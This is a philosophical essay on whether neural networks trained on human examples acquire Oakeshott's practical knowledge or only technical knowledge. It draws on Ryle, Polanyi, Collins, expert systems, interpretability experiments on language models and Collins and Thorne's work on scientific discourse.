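# Whether machine learning from human examples acquires practical or only technical knowledge

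## Practical and technical knowledge, and how machines learn from examples

A recipe for hollandaise sauce gives the quantities of egg yolk, butter and lemon juice and the order in which to combine them over a low heat. Two people can follow it line by line, and one of them will still scramble the eggs. The better cook notices that the yolks are about to set and lifts the pan away, but if asked how she knew, she may only be able to say that it looked wrong. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what she has that the recipe lacks. It might be further information that a longer recipe could include, or a different sort of knowledge that no recipe could include and that people pick up only by cooking alongside other cooks.

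The same question now arises about machines. For decades programmers tried to put human skill into computers by writing it out as rules, but this failed for many ordinary skills, from recognising a face to holding a conversation. Artificial neural networks can now do many of these things. Their behaviour depends on numerical settings, which a training process derives from examples of what people have written, done and judged. The networks may have acquired the practical knowledge that a recipe leaves out, or only a very large amount of the technical knowledge that a recipe contains. Choosing between these answers, or rejecting the choice, requires a clear idea of both kinds of knowledge and of what training does.

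### Oakeshott's two kinds of knowledge

The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew this distinction in *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), where he argued that every skilled activity involves both technical and practical knowledge. People can formulate technical knowledge precisely, as rules, directions or maxims. The Highway Code contains some of the technique of driving, and the cookery book contains the technique of cookery. Practical knowledge "exists only in use", and nobody can put it into rules. Oakeshott saw it as common and widely shared, not mystical, but people share it by means other than formulated doctrine. It shows in customary ways of doing things, in taste and in judgement.

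Oakeshott counts a technique as technical knowledge if someone with enough insight could write it down, even if nobody has yet. This makes the distinction hard to test. If a food scientist works out what the cook was responding to and publishes it as a temperature, Oakeshott's defender can reply that this part of her skill was technical all along, and can say the same about the next part. The claim that some practical knowledge always remains has content only if the defender is willing to name, in advance, a skill that nobody will be able to write down.

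Oakeshott called technical and practical knowledge "distinguishable but inseparable". He thought a doctor needs practical knowledge to decide what to do, as in diagnosis, and not only to know how to do it, as in bedside manner. He also rejected the view that technique deals with means and practice with ends. On his account each task draws on both sorts of knowledge, so nobody can settle which sort a machine has learned by classifying its tasks as technical or practical.

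Technical and practical knowledge differ most in how people acquire them. A student can get technique from a book or a correspondence course, learn much of it by heart and apply it mechanically. Oakeshott held that practical knowledge passes only by apprenticeship, through continuous contact with someone who practises the activity. A young scientist learning method from a senior one also learns to sense when the method is leading her astray, often without being able to say what she has learned.

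Rationalism, in Oakeshott's sense, is the belief that all knowledge is technical, and that what he called practical knowledge is really a kind of ignorance. His main target was politics, especially the planner who acts as if a society had no inherited arrangements. He traced the attitude to the early seventeenth century and to Francis Bacon, who wanted a method of inquiry made of rules that anyone could memorize and apply to any subject without further intelligence. The rationalist overlooks the knowledge that every learner brings to a technique, which is never complete in itself. A person who knows the rules of one game learns the next game faster, and nobody could teach even the rules of a game to someone who knew nothing.

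Oakeshott argued that people extract rules from a practice that is already going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) notes that he called these rules "abridgments" of customs, habits and skills. In a passage that a reader posted on Goodreads, he described the cookery book as an abstract of somebody's knowledge of how to cook, "the stepchild, not the parent of the activity", and said that a man with only the book to guide him could never begin. In a later essay, which McIntyre quotes in *The Critique of Scientism*, he accepted that practitioners can afterwards turn part of their know-how into propositions, "but never the whole". The part they have put into words may be called the written residue of a practice. Its size matters a good deal here because written text is the largest single source from which networks learn.

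Oakeshott's examples of cooking, painting and poetry show that technique alone is not enough to do these things well, but, as McIntyre points out, they do little to show that technique is necessary. A grandmother who has never opened a cookery book still seems able to cook. Oakeshott calls technical and practical knowledge "inseparable", but it may be that only technical knowledge depends on the other. His view also does not imply that experienced practitioners are infallible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, experience and judgement go wrong too.

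### Ryle's regress

Oakeshott mostly described practical knowledge. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an argument for it in a November 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. McIntyre thinks the two men probably arrived at their views independently. Ryle contrasted knowing how to do something with knowing that something is so. Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Ryle was attacking a doctrine he called intellectualism, on which an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a suitable rule and then acts on it.

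1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered the right rule, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. Out of all the rules she knows, the cook has to pick the one that bears on this pan at this moment, and see how it applies.
3. By the supposition, she can do that intelligently only if she has first considered a further rule, about which rules to pick and how to apply them.
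4. Considering the further rule is also something she can do well or badly, so it calls for another rule behind it, and so on without end.
5. No intelligent act could then ever begin. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. At some point a person applies a rule well without consulting another.

Ryle added a related argument about the step from thought to action. Even if the cook has settled on exactly the right rule, something must still take her from contemplating it to moving the pan. If that is more contemplation, she still has to get from thinking to acting. If it is not, then there is a use of intelligence that does not consist in considering a proposition, which is what Ryle wanted to show.

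Ryle gives the example of a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite any of them on demand, but he still plays stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or what it would mean to follow it. Hertzberg gives a more everyday example in *Acting Automatically* (2023). To follow an instruction manual, a person must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that knowledge were a further set of instructions, he would need another set to follow those.

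Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, argues that the intellectualist can't escape this problem by saying that the skilled person consults her rules unconsciously. An unconscious rule would still have to be applied at the right moment and in the right way, which is what the intellectualist brought in rules to explain.

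But the regress concerns only how skill operates, and leaves open how much of a skill an observer could describe. Ryle thought that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds. Izaak Walton did this for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning, by extracting principles from people who already had the skill. Such principles help novices, but Ryle objected to treating them as the hidden cause of an expert's performance. Using the same image as Oakeshott, he called the acknowledgement of a rule a "step-child" of its intelligent application.

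A computer also escapes the regress in one sense, because its circuits carry out each instruction without consulting another. The part of Ryle's problem that remains for a programmer is fitting rules to cases. Someone has to specify, in terms the machine can detect, when a sauce is about to curdle, which is what the good cook could not explain.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave this inarticulate part of skill its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton quotes Polanyi's dictum from *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

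Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular acts, which she knows only through what they contribute to staying upright. If she turns her full attention to them, she wobbles. Polanyi knew that motion studies could identify some of these acts, and he thought the results useful in training, but the learner would still have to discover the knack of coordinating them. He said the same of medicine, where a student can read about symptoms in a textbook, but the reading is useless until he has learned to apply it at the bedside. However well a teacher explains, the pupil has to discover by his own effort what the teacher could not tell him.

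*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* distinguishes two readings of Polanyi's dictum that we can know more than we can tell. It might mean that people cannot tell everything they know at one moment, or that they can never tell some of it. The distinction matters for cycling, because Polanyi himself published a formula for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α while travelling at speed v should steer into the fall along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by calculating this, but the sociologist Harry Collins remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might, and concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton finds this conclusion strange, because he sees no reason why a robot's abilities should alter what a human cyclist knows. He argues that the formula describes the task, not how a cyclist does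 it.

I think Thornton is right about this, and the point also applies to networks. A given performer may do a task without working by rules, even if someone could write rules for it.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from being explicit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. His example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new design of laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. For example, machines can take over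 much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who eat bread. Collins believes that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that the collective kind will resist this "as far as we can foresee". The three kinds usually occur together in a single activity.

He also argues that machines know nothing because they do not share human social life. In a passage from his 2010 book, reproduced in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he lists neural nets with paint sprayers among the things that the term "mechanism" suits better. If the terms are used this way, no performance, however good, could show that a network has tacit knowledge. Evidence can help answer the narrower question of whether a network has the competence that tacit knowledge gives people.

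Related ideas appear in economics and the study of government. Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is dispersed among millions of people, each familiar with local and passing circumstances, and that no central planner could gather it in one place. James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical, local know-how of people such as farmers and sailors. He thought large state schemes override this know-how and work less well as a result.

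### Two claims that need separate tests

Much of this writing conflates two claims. The negative claim is that rules cannot capture competence. Polanyi makes this claim about science in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), saying that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. The positive claim is that competence can be acquired only by taking part in a practice with people who already have it.

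Oakeshott argues that because the master cannot formulate what he knows, the pupil must acquire it by continuous contact. This does not necessarily follow. Even if nobody can state a competence, recordings or writing might preserve enough traces of it for a learner to recover it without meeting a practitioner. Conversely, Collins's laser builders needed personal contact, even though a colleague could have explained much of what they were missing in a short note.

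The success of networks gives a reason to doubt the positive claim, because a network learns from the products of a practice and does not obviously take part in one. It does not by itself refute the negative claim, since nobody wrote rules for the network, though the numbers inside it might amount to rules in another notation.

It is also hard to tell competence from its imitation. Ryle distinguished drill, which can teach a circus seal complicated tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit learning to read maps to spot and correct his own mistakes. On a familiar route, a drilled recruit and a trained one may perform alike. A network may likewise rely on a surface regularity, a statistical pattern that yields the right output in familiar cases without the competence that normally produces it. Good results on cases close to the training examples cannot rule this out.

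### Writing rules and fitting weights

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules obtained from human experts. To build one, an engineer interviews an expert about how she makes decisions and turns her answers into rules such as "if the yolks are thickening at the edge and the pan is steaming, then take the pan off the heat". The program stores facts about the current case. A component called the inference engine finds a rule whose conditions those facts meet, adds the rule's conclusion to the store, and repeats until it reaches a recommendation. Some systems instead start from a possible conclusion and look for facts that would support it. When the program makes a mistake, the expert explains what the rules overlooked, and the engineer adds or amends a rule.

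Anyone who can read the rules can trace how such a program reached its answer. But the engineer can put in only what the expert manages to put into words, and must express every condition in terms the program can check. A condition like "steaming" needs a sensor to detect it or a person to type it in. Expert systems therefore contain, by design, technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense.

A programmer building a neural network writes no rules about sauces. The network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program then repeatedly has the network make a prediction for an example, measures how far the prediction is from the right answer,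 and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

A case with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let a program predict the roasting time of a joint by multiplying its mass x, in kilograms, by a weight w, which starts at 20. For a joint of 2 kilograms the prediction is 40 minutes. The cook whose example is in the training data took 60. A common measure of error is the squared difference, (wx − y)², where y is the right answer; here it is 400. Calculus gives the rate at which this error changes as w changes, 2(wx − y)x, which comes to −80. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the error. The rule for the adjustment is

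new w = old w − η × (rate of change of the error),

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the programmer chooses. With η at 0.05 the weight moves from 20 to 24, the prediction from 40 minutes to 48, and the squared error from 400 to 144. Another example will move the weight again. Large networks have billions of weights, and a method called backpropagation works backwards from the output to find the corresponding rate of change for every one of them.

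The procedure for text is broadly the same. The training program takes a passage that somebody has written, such as "whisk the yolks until they thicken", and gives the network the words up to and including "they". The network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word the writer actually used. If "thicken" received a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61; if an adjustment of the weights raises that probability to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. Nobody has to label the grammar or explain what happens to egg when it heats up. The adjustments tend to strengthen whatever in the weights helps to predict the next word.

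Engineers have described this whole procedure in textbooks. But no one composed the settings it produces, and a person who reads them finds only numbers.

Human examples reach networks as text, demonstrations and feedback. In text such as books, web pages, conversations, manuals and computer code, people describe what they do and, when the activity consists of writing or talking, also do it. A demonstration is a recorded human performance that a network is trained to reproduce. For example, a person might guide a robot's arm through whisking a sauce while the equipment records camera images and movements. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. People give feedback by comparing or scoring a network's outputs. They need not describe or perform the skill, and may only indicate which of two results they prefer.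 Engineers often use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, whose scores then guide further training of the first.

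## The view that trained networks acquire practical knowledge

Oakeshott and Ryle made their case before anyone had seriously tried to program a computer to do skilled work. When programmers did try, they first gave computers rules and later examples, and the examples often worked where the rules had not. Some people conclude that the critics of rationalism were right, and that networks have acquired the knowledge that the rules left out.

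1. In many skilled activities, competent people do more than follow the rules that they or anyone else can write down.
2. For several decades engineers gave computers written rules for these activities, and the computers did them badly.
3. Networks that learned from examples, without anyone supplying rules, now do many of the same activities well.
4. Something in a network must account for its success. Since nobody put rules in, it must have come from whatever the examples contain beyond the rules.
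5. What a skilled performance contains beyond the rules is practical knowledge. So the networks have acquired practical knowledge.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion if they can explain the networks' success another way. Step 2 provides much of the argument's support, because the engineers who wrote the rules were not trying to prove Oakeshott right.

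### How far written rules got

MYCIN, an expert system that a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules about bacterial infections. It asked a doctor questions about a patient, identified the likely organisms and recommended antibiotics. Outside specialists judged its recommendations alongside those of Stanford physicians, without knowing which were which, and rated the program at least as highly. Oakeshott gave diagnosis as an example of work that calls for practical knowledge, so this result counts against any claim that rules always fall short.

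But a doctor using MYCIN examined the patient, decided how her observations fitted the program's questions, and typed in the answers. The program applied its rules only after she had turned the patient's condition into a list of facts, so she still did the hard part of fitting rules to cases.

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense that programs like MYCIN lacked, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. After decades of work and millions of hand-written statements, Cyc still did not have the general grasp of everyday language that Lenat had hoped for. Builders of smaller systems had a similar problem, which they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An expert would state a rule, reject the program's conclusion in a case where the rule plainly applied, and then add an exception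 that had exceptions too.

The philosopher Barry Smith (1997) writes in *The Connectionist Mind* that defenders of rule-based AI could treat an expert's intuition as very fast, unconscious processing of rules that a theorist could in principle write out. Tanney rejected this idea on philosophical grounds, and engineers tried to build systems on it. Their systems coped with tidy, artificial worlds in which only a few things varied, but broke down almost at once when anyone extended them to messier cases. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two long-standing critics of rule-based AI, concluded in 1988 that it was failing because it wrongly assumed that "there must be a theory of every domain". They saw neural networks as free of that assumption, and counted Polanyi among the philosophers who had anticipated them.

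The failures of expert systems do not fully support the Dreyfus brothers' conclusion. Thirty years of attempts show that writing the rules is very hard. This may be because no such rules exist, but it may also be because there are far too many for a team to write, or because they refer to fine differences in sight and sound that nobody has words for. The billions of weights in a large network make it fairly plausible that there are simply too many rules. The history of expert systems supports the claim that nobody has managed to formulate practical knowledge, which is weaker than Oakeshott's claim that nobody ever could.

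### Learning what people could have explained

In *Polanyi's Revenge* (2021), an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts this history but is unhappy about what came next. He grants that programming explicit knowledge into computers failed for tasks such as recognising faces and voices, because people have no conscious theory of how they do them. Learning succeeded at these tasks once the internet had made labelled examples plentiful. He points out that AI developed in almost the reverse order to a baby, with expert systems and chess programs arriving long before competent perception.

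Kambhampati complains that researchers then started to treat learning from data as the only respectable method, even for tasks that people designed and can explain in full. In a 2019 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had jokingly called giving computers task-specific knowledge "intelligent design". (Richard Sutton's bitter lesson, that general methods using more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, reflects the same outlook.) Kambhampati mentions anecdotal reports of companies that convert their written procedures into training data so that a network can learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's manual and insists on learning everything by watching colleagues. The employee might notice things that the manual leaves out, but would be very inefficient.

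He also thinks that neglecting explicit knowledge makes systems harder to understand and less safe. One of his examples is a commercially approved melanoma detection program that was easily misled by surgical ink marks next to harmless moles. A doctor could have told the program's builders in one sentence that ink is irrelevant.

Part of the complaint is out of date, since anyone can now paste a company's procedures, written in plain English, into a language model's instructions, though the model may not follow them reliably. Kambhampati himself asked for systems that combine learning with advice, and he called doing so in a principled way an open problem.

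One of his cases weakens the argument from success more than he says. Researchers trained a network to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although a few simple rules govern the puzzle completely. The network's success doesn't show that it learned something about the cube that no rule can express. A network can learn from examples what a person could have written down, so the move from step 4 to step 5 fails as a general principle. To show that a network's competence is practical knowledge, a defender of the view has to appeal to the task or to what training builds inside the network, and not just to the fact that it learned from examples.

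### A critic of planning and the first networks

One reason to expect a connection is that Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, also wrote *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain sorts sensory input. In it, he asks the reader to imagine a machine that drops balls measuring 16, 18, 28, 31, 32 and 40 millimetres into one receptacle, and balls measuring 17, 22, 30 and 35 millimetres into another. The balls in a receptacle have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the others, so they form a class only because the machine treats them alike.

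Hayek then makes the machine more complicated. A ball might light up both a red lamp and a green one, and so belong to two classes. A blue lamp might come on only when certain balls arrive together. The responses at one level might become the things that the next level sorts. Hayek's thesis is that the nervous system becomes a sorter of this kind if connections form between nerve fibres that carry impulses at the same time. The brain can then classify things without a rule or definition stating what the members of a class share.

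The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt cited this work in *The Perceptron* (1958), which described one of the first artificial neural networks that could learn. A grid of sensors fed a layer of "association" units through random connections, and these fed a set of response units. When a response occurred, the association units active at the time gained in strength, which made the same stimulus more likely to produce the same response. Rosenblatt based his theory on a position he attributed to Hayek, to the psychologist Donald Hebb and to two others, and he called the work of Hebb and Hayek the "most suggestive" for his purposes. He also complained that theorists in this group had been inexact, so that it was often hard to judge whether the systems they described would work.

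Hayek was thus a source of ideas for early neural networks, though he supplied no working method. In *How to Make a Class*, the media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli (2021) calls *The Sensory Order* the first systematic treatise on connectionism, the approach that explains thinking by networks of simple connected units. He is critical of Hayek, however, arguing that he used the theory to support an ideological picture of the market. Whether Hayek was first is also open to dispute. Smith notes that Hebb had published a very similar view in 1949, and that Hebb's version gave later researchers one of their standard models. In both accounts, a connection strengthens whenever two fibres are active together, without any measurement of error, whereas the training that produces today's large networks adjusts every weight to reduce a measured error.

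Critics of rationalism need not be sceptical about machines. Hayek, for example, thought it "at least conceivable" that the order we call mind could be built from electrical or other components. His mechanism also has no place for a master or an apprentice, since it requires only that some impulses keep occurring together. But the fact that a critic of rationalism proposed this idea doesn't show that the machines it inspired have practical knowledge.

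### Whether networks work as Polanyi thought people do

The philosopher Charles Lowney argues for a closer connection. In *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy* (2026), he calls the recent advance of AI "a strong validation of Polanyi's insights" about how knowing happens. He develops the comparison in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), starting from Polanyi's idea that a person attends from many clues to the whole they make up. He illustrates this with a portrait of the journalist Ida B. Wells made from small photographs of other people. A viewer sees Wells by way of the photographs, but loses sight of her face when studying them one at a time.

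Similarly, a network combines many inputs into an output that none of them contains. Each occurrence of the word "coffee" is only a sound or a string of letters, but Lowney thinks that a network integrates many occurrences into something more like a concept. He also compares training to learning a physical skill. A martial arts student can try for months to follow an instructor's directions and then suddenly discover how to put the power of his hips into a punch. Backpropagation likewise works back from an error towards a better performance, without anyone specifying the right adjustment in advance. Engineers also have trouble saying what a network's intermediate layers do, much as a skilled person has trouble specifying the clues she relies on.

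Some of these likenesses are weaker than others because they also hold for expert systems. The expert system MYCIN combined many inputs into a result that none of them contained whenever it drew a diagnosis from symptoms and test results. Lowney also relies on Polanyi's view that no machine, not even a sieve, can be fully understood through physics and chemistry, because physics can't be used to tell a working machine from a broken one. If so, expert systems are irreducible too, and irreducibility can't explain why networks succeeded where expert systems failed.

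The comparison between hidden layers and tacit clues also confuses two difficulties. Polanyi's cyclist wobbles when she turns her attention to her own muscles. A network isn't attending to anything, and an engineer can record every number in it while it runs without disturbing it, but he doesn't know what the numbers mean. The comparison with training holds up better, because both the student and the network learn through repeated correction what an instructor could not have spelled out. Nobody can tell the student exactly which muscles to tense, and nobody tells the network which weights to change.

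Polanyi thought that tacit knowing separated people from machines, so this confirmation would have surprised him. Lowney keeps a version of that boundary, saying that machines do not dwell in a body or experience the meaning that their clues add up to. He usually writes that networks "mimic" or "model" tacit knowing. His validation therefore supports Polanyi's account of the structure of knowing, but not the claim that networks know anything.

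The success of driverless cars does little to settle whether trained networks acquire practical knowledge. According to Lowney, Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive, because driving rests on skills that nobody can lay out as instructions. Collins also argued that they would not drive in traffic, because that takes social knowledge. Cars now do drive themselves through traffic. On Collins's account of explanation, when a machine performs a bodily skill, this shows that the skill could always have been made explicit. Lowney holds that a machine might perform the skill without making it any more explicable. If both views fit the same result, choosing between them requires examining what happens inside the machine.

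### A test for tacit knowledge inside a network

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions for such a test in 1990, and Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can meet them. Tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, is stronger than merely conforming to the rule and weaker than storing a statement of it. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may conform to "pointy ears mean cat", but if all the cats in the photographs also have slit pupils, it conforms equally well to "slit pupils mean cat". Its behaviour on those photographs doesn't show which rule it uses, if either. A system such as Cyc, by contrast, stores a statement and retrieves it when needed. A system with tacit knowledge stores no statement of the rule, but some part of its machinery carries out what the rule describes.

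Davies set three conditions for this. Under *semantic description*, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as words do. Under *causal systematicity*, when several inputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism must carry all of them to their outputs. Under *syntactic structure*, those inputs must share some property that the system can detect and that sends them to the common mechanism. (This use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

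Budding's example is a small network that names the city where a landmark stands. Suppose it answers "Paris" to three prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in". It might have memorised three separate pairs of prompt and answer, or it might be causally systematic, with one component that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris and contributes to all three answers. Both networks would give the same answers, but an experimenter can tell them apart by altering their parts. If she changes the memorised answer to the first prompt to "Rome", the other two prompts still produce "Paris". If she changes the shared component so that it links the Eiffel Tower to Rome, all three answers become "Rome", while prompts about the Brandenburg Gate still produce "Berlin".

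Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could meet his condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The word "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee". Because inputs about coffee share no single property, he saw nothing to guarantee that they would all reach the same mechanism. Budding replies that his condition is too strict. Language models turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that it is enough for related inputs to have similar embeddings, because the similarity can lead them along similar paths through the network.

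This reply makes the condition much easier to meet. Closeness comes in degrees, and two inputs can be close without going through the same mechanism. Budding concedes that it is hard to confirm the paths are identical, and her case rests mostly on experiments that test causal systematicity more directly.

Kevin Meng and colleagues carried out the main experiments in 2022, on an early language model, GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a factual sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. Certain components in the middle layers mattered most. The researchers then changed the weights there to insert a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Budding reports that the model mostly gave the new answer to paraphrases too, and that its answers about unrelated facts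 mostly stayed the same. In another of her examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin said that a person walking to it passes the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one entry in a table of memorised sentences would not change the answers to paraphrases or related questions.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to related prompts, and sometimes changed answers they should have left alone. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing had identified. The tracing may therefore not show where the model stores a fact, and a fact may be spread over several layers. Even so, these experiments give step 4 of the argument some support that good performance alone can't, because they are evidence that, for some facts, training built a mechanism that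 works across many wordings.

### Davies's notion and Oakeshott's

But the edited model held the location of the Eiffel Tower, which any guidebook gives. In Oakeshott's terms, this is plainly technical knowledge. Davies and Oakeshott both describe knowledge that its possessor has not put into words, but Davies uses "tacit" to describe how a system holds a rule, which may itself be easy to state, whereas Oakeshott's practical knowledge cannot be stated.

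Davies's notion differs enough from Ryle's that it could support the opposing view, that networks acquire only technical knowledge. Ryle objected to treating a rule that an observer has extracted from a skill as the hidden cause of the skilled performance. Davies's conditions specify when such a rule does correspond to a cause inside the system. If language models met these conditions for everything they can do, the natural conclusion would be that networks contain a great deal of technical knowledge in an unusual format. Polanyi's notion differs from both because it concerns what a person attends from while attending to something else, and Davies's conditions don't mention attention.

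Budding also describes a stronger sense of "tacit" that is closer to Oakeshott's idea of practical knowledge. A network would have tacit knowledge in this sense if some structure guided its behaviour and nobody could describe in meaningful terms, even in principle, what that structure represented. The editing experiments can't reveal such a structure, because a researcher running one has to say which fact she is changing and which prompts should change with it. The method can find only what somebody can already put into words, so its successes are evidence about the part of a network's learning that can be stated. Other evidence would be needed to show that a network also has the kind of knowledge the good cook could not explain.

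### Success without apprenticeship

A network's success may also rest on a surface regularity. Budding describes a program that correctly labelled photographs of horses. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that it was responding to a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the watermark did not lower the program's scores. The ink marks that misled the melanoma program are a similar case.

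Besides using a shortcut like this, a network could succeed by a sound method that differs from the human one. The robot that Collins imagined, riding a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, would really be able to balance, though not in the way people do. A defender of the view has to exclude this possibility as well. Shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change, so wide and reliable success is evidence against them, but it is much weaker evidence against a different but sound method.

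If some networks do have what the rules left out, though, that would give some support to the critics' negative claim that rules cannot capture competence. It would mean that people's performances contain something useful that decades of rule-writing missed.

The success of trained networks cannot vindicate the whole of Oakeshott's account, which includes the claim that a learner needs contact with practitioners. If a network trained on stored text has practical knowledge, then apprenticeship is how human beings usually get such knowledge, but not the only way to get it. If apprenticeship is necessary, then the network has something else, however well it performs.

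A defender of Oakeshott could try to count training as a kind of apprenticeship, and Lowney does compare programmers who deliberately adjust a network's weights with instructors who correct a pupil. But when a program changes weights to bring a prediction closer to a recorded word, no practitioner is watching or judging the attempt. The defender might do better to give up the claim that learning requires contact with a practitioner, and keep the weaker claim that this kind of competence has to originate with practitioners, even if a learner can acquire it from what they leave behind. A network trained on human examples is consistent with the weaker claim, because its training data exist only because many people already knew how to cook, argue, diagnose and drive, and left traces of doing so.

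## The view that trained networks copy only what practice has put into words

A network trained on the traces that skilled people leave behind can learn only what leaves a trace. For a language model, the traces are nearly all text. Some critics conclude that such a model has acquired only the part of a practice that has been put into writing. It does well on subjects that people have already discussed and written up, and on this view the credit belongs to the people who wrote about them.

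Harry Collins, the sociologist who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, has developed this view with the computer scientist Simon Thorne. Their *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) compares how scientists build knowledge with how language models gather it. Collins and Thorne think networks outdid earlier programs because networks come much closer to having a place in human society, which is where a sociologist expects to find knowledge. But networks don't fully have that place, because experts form their judgement largely by talking to one another.

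### From talk to settled text

When a scientific idea is new, almost nothing has been written about it. According to Collins and Thorne, the people who can judge it belong to a small group who know each other, and they argue about it mostly in speech, often next to the apparatus. (Emails between people who have already met count as speech.) If the idea survives, the group slowly comes to agree about it, and its members put more of what they know into preprints and journal articles, making some of their tacit knowledge explicit but never all of it. In a few fields, such as molecular biology, researchers agree so completely about methods that they mostly solve set puzzles. Collins and Thorne call these fields hypernormal and see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to them.

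A language model learns only from the written stages of this process. While experts are still only talking about a question, the model has nothing to learn from. The first papers disagree with each other, so a model trained on them gives unreliable answers. Once the experts nearly agree, most of the text supports the same answer and the model's answers become sound.

With still more text, a different failure appears, which Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. The standard answer to a famous problem becomes so dominant that the model gives it even when a change in the question has made that answer absurd. They borrow an example from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a nuclear isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, which is the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts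 out alive.

Oakeshott separated knowledge that people can formulate from knowledge they can't. Collins and Thorne put much more weight on timing. They hold that people may eventually write down a given piece of know-how, but by then the practice has produced more. Their view is easier to test than Oakeshott's because it predicts that models will fail on whatever practitioners know now but have not yet written about.

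### A paper that physicists would not read

Collins and Thorne's main example of unwritten judgement comes from a small survey that Collins describes in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. In late 2010 a physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a paper about gravitational waves. Physicists were trying to detect these waves with interferometers, which send light along evacuated paths. Clapham argued that no such instrument could work unless the light travelled through a material medium. If he was right, a billion-dollar international programme could never have succeeded. He worked in a university physics department, and one specialist thought the paper professionally done.

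Collins emailed it to a dozen scientists in the field and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. He combined their reasons with his own knowledge of the field:

- Physicists can't read everything, and their training directs them to some journals and away from others. (Collins added this reason himself.)
- The style was wrong. One respondent thought that the abstract protested too much.
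- Eight of the ten had never heard of the journal, nine had never heard of the author, and none had heard of the paper.
- The author had little record of accomplishment. Some respondents looked him up on the web and found almost nothing recent outside fringe journals.
- Four respondents noticed that he mostly cited himself and a few papers in the same journal or equally obscure ones.
- The paper attacked relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously. One senior theorist had ignored them since the mid-1990s, which was later than most of his colleagues.

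Only one respondent said he could reject the paper on technical grounds alone, and he was relying on old calculations whose premises Clapham disputed.

Anyone could write these reasons down, as Collins did, but he calls most of them tacit because using them takes a standard that nobody has stated. Collins had never heard of the journal or the author either. Even after decades among these physicists, he could conclude nothing from this because he didn't know what a physicist ought to have heard of. A reader could count self-citations but would not know how many are too many, and a respondent pointed out that Collins's own article had about as many as Clapham's. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs. Collins, the reader and this physicist were all in the position of Ryle's stupid chess player, who knows the maxims but can't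 tell when one applies.

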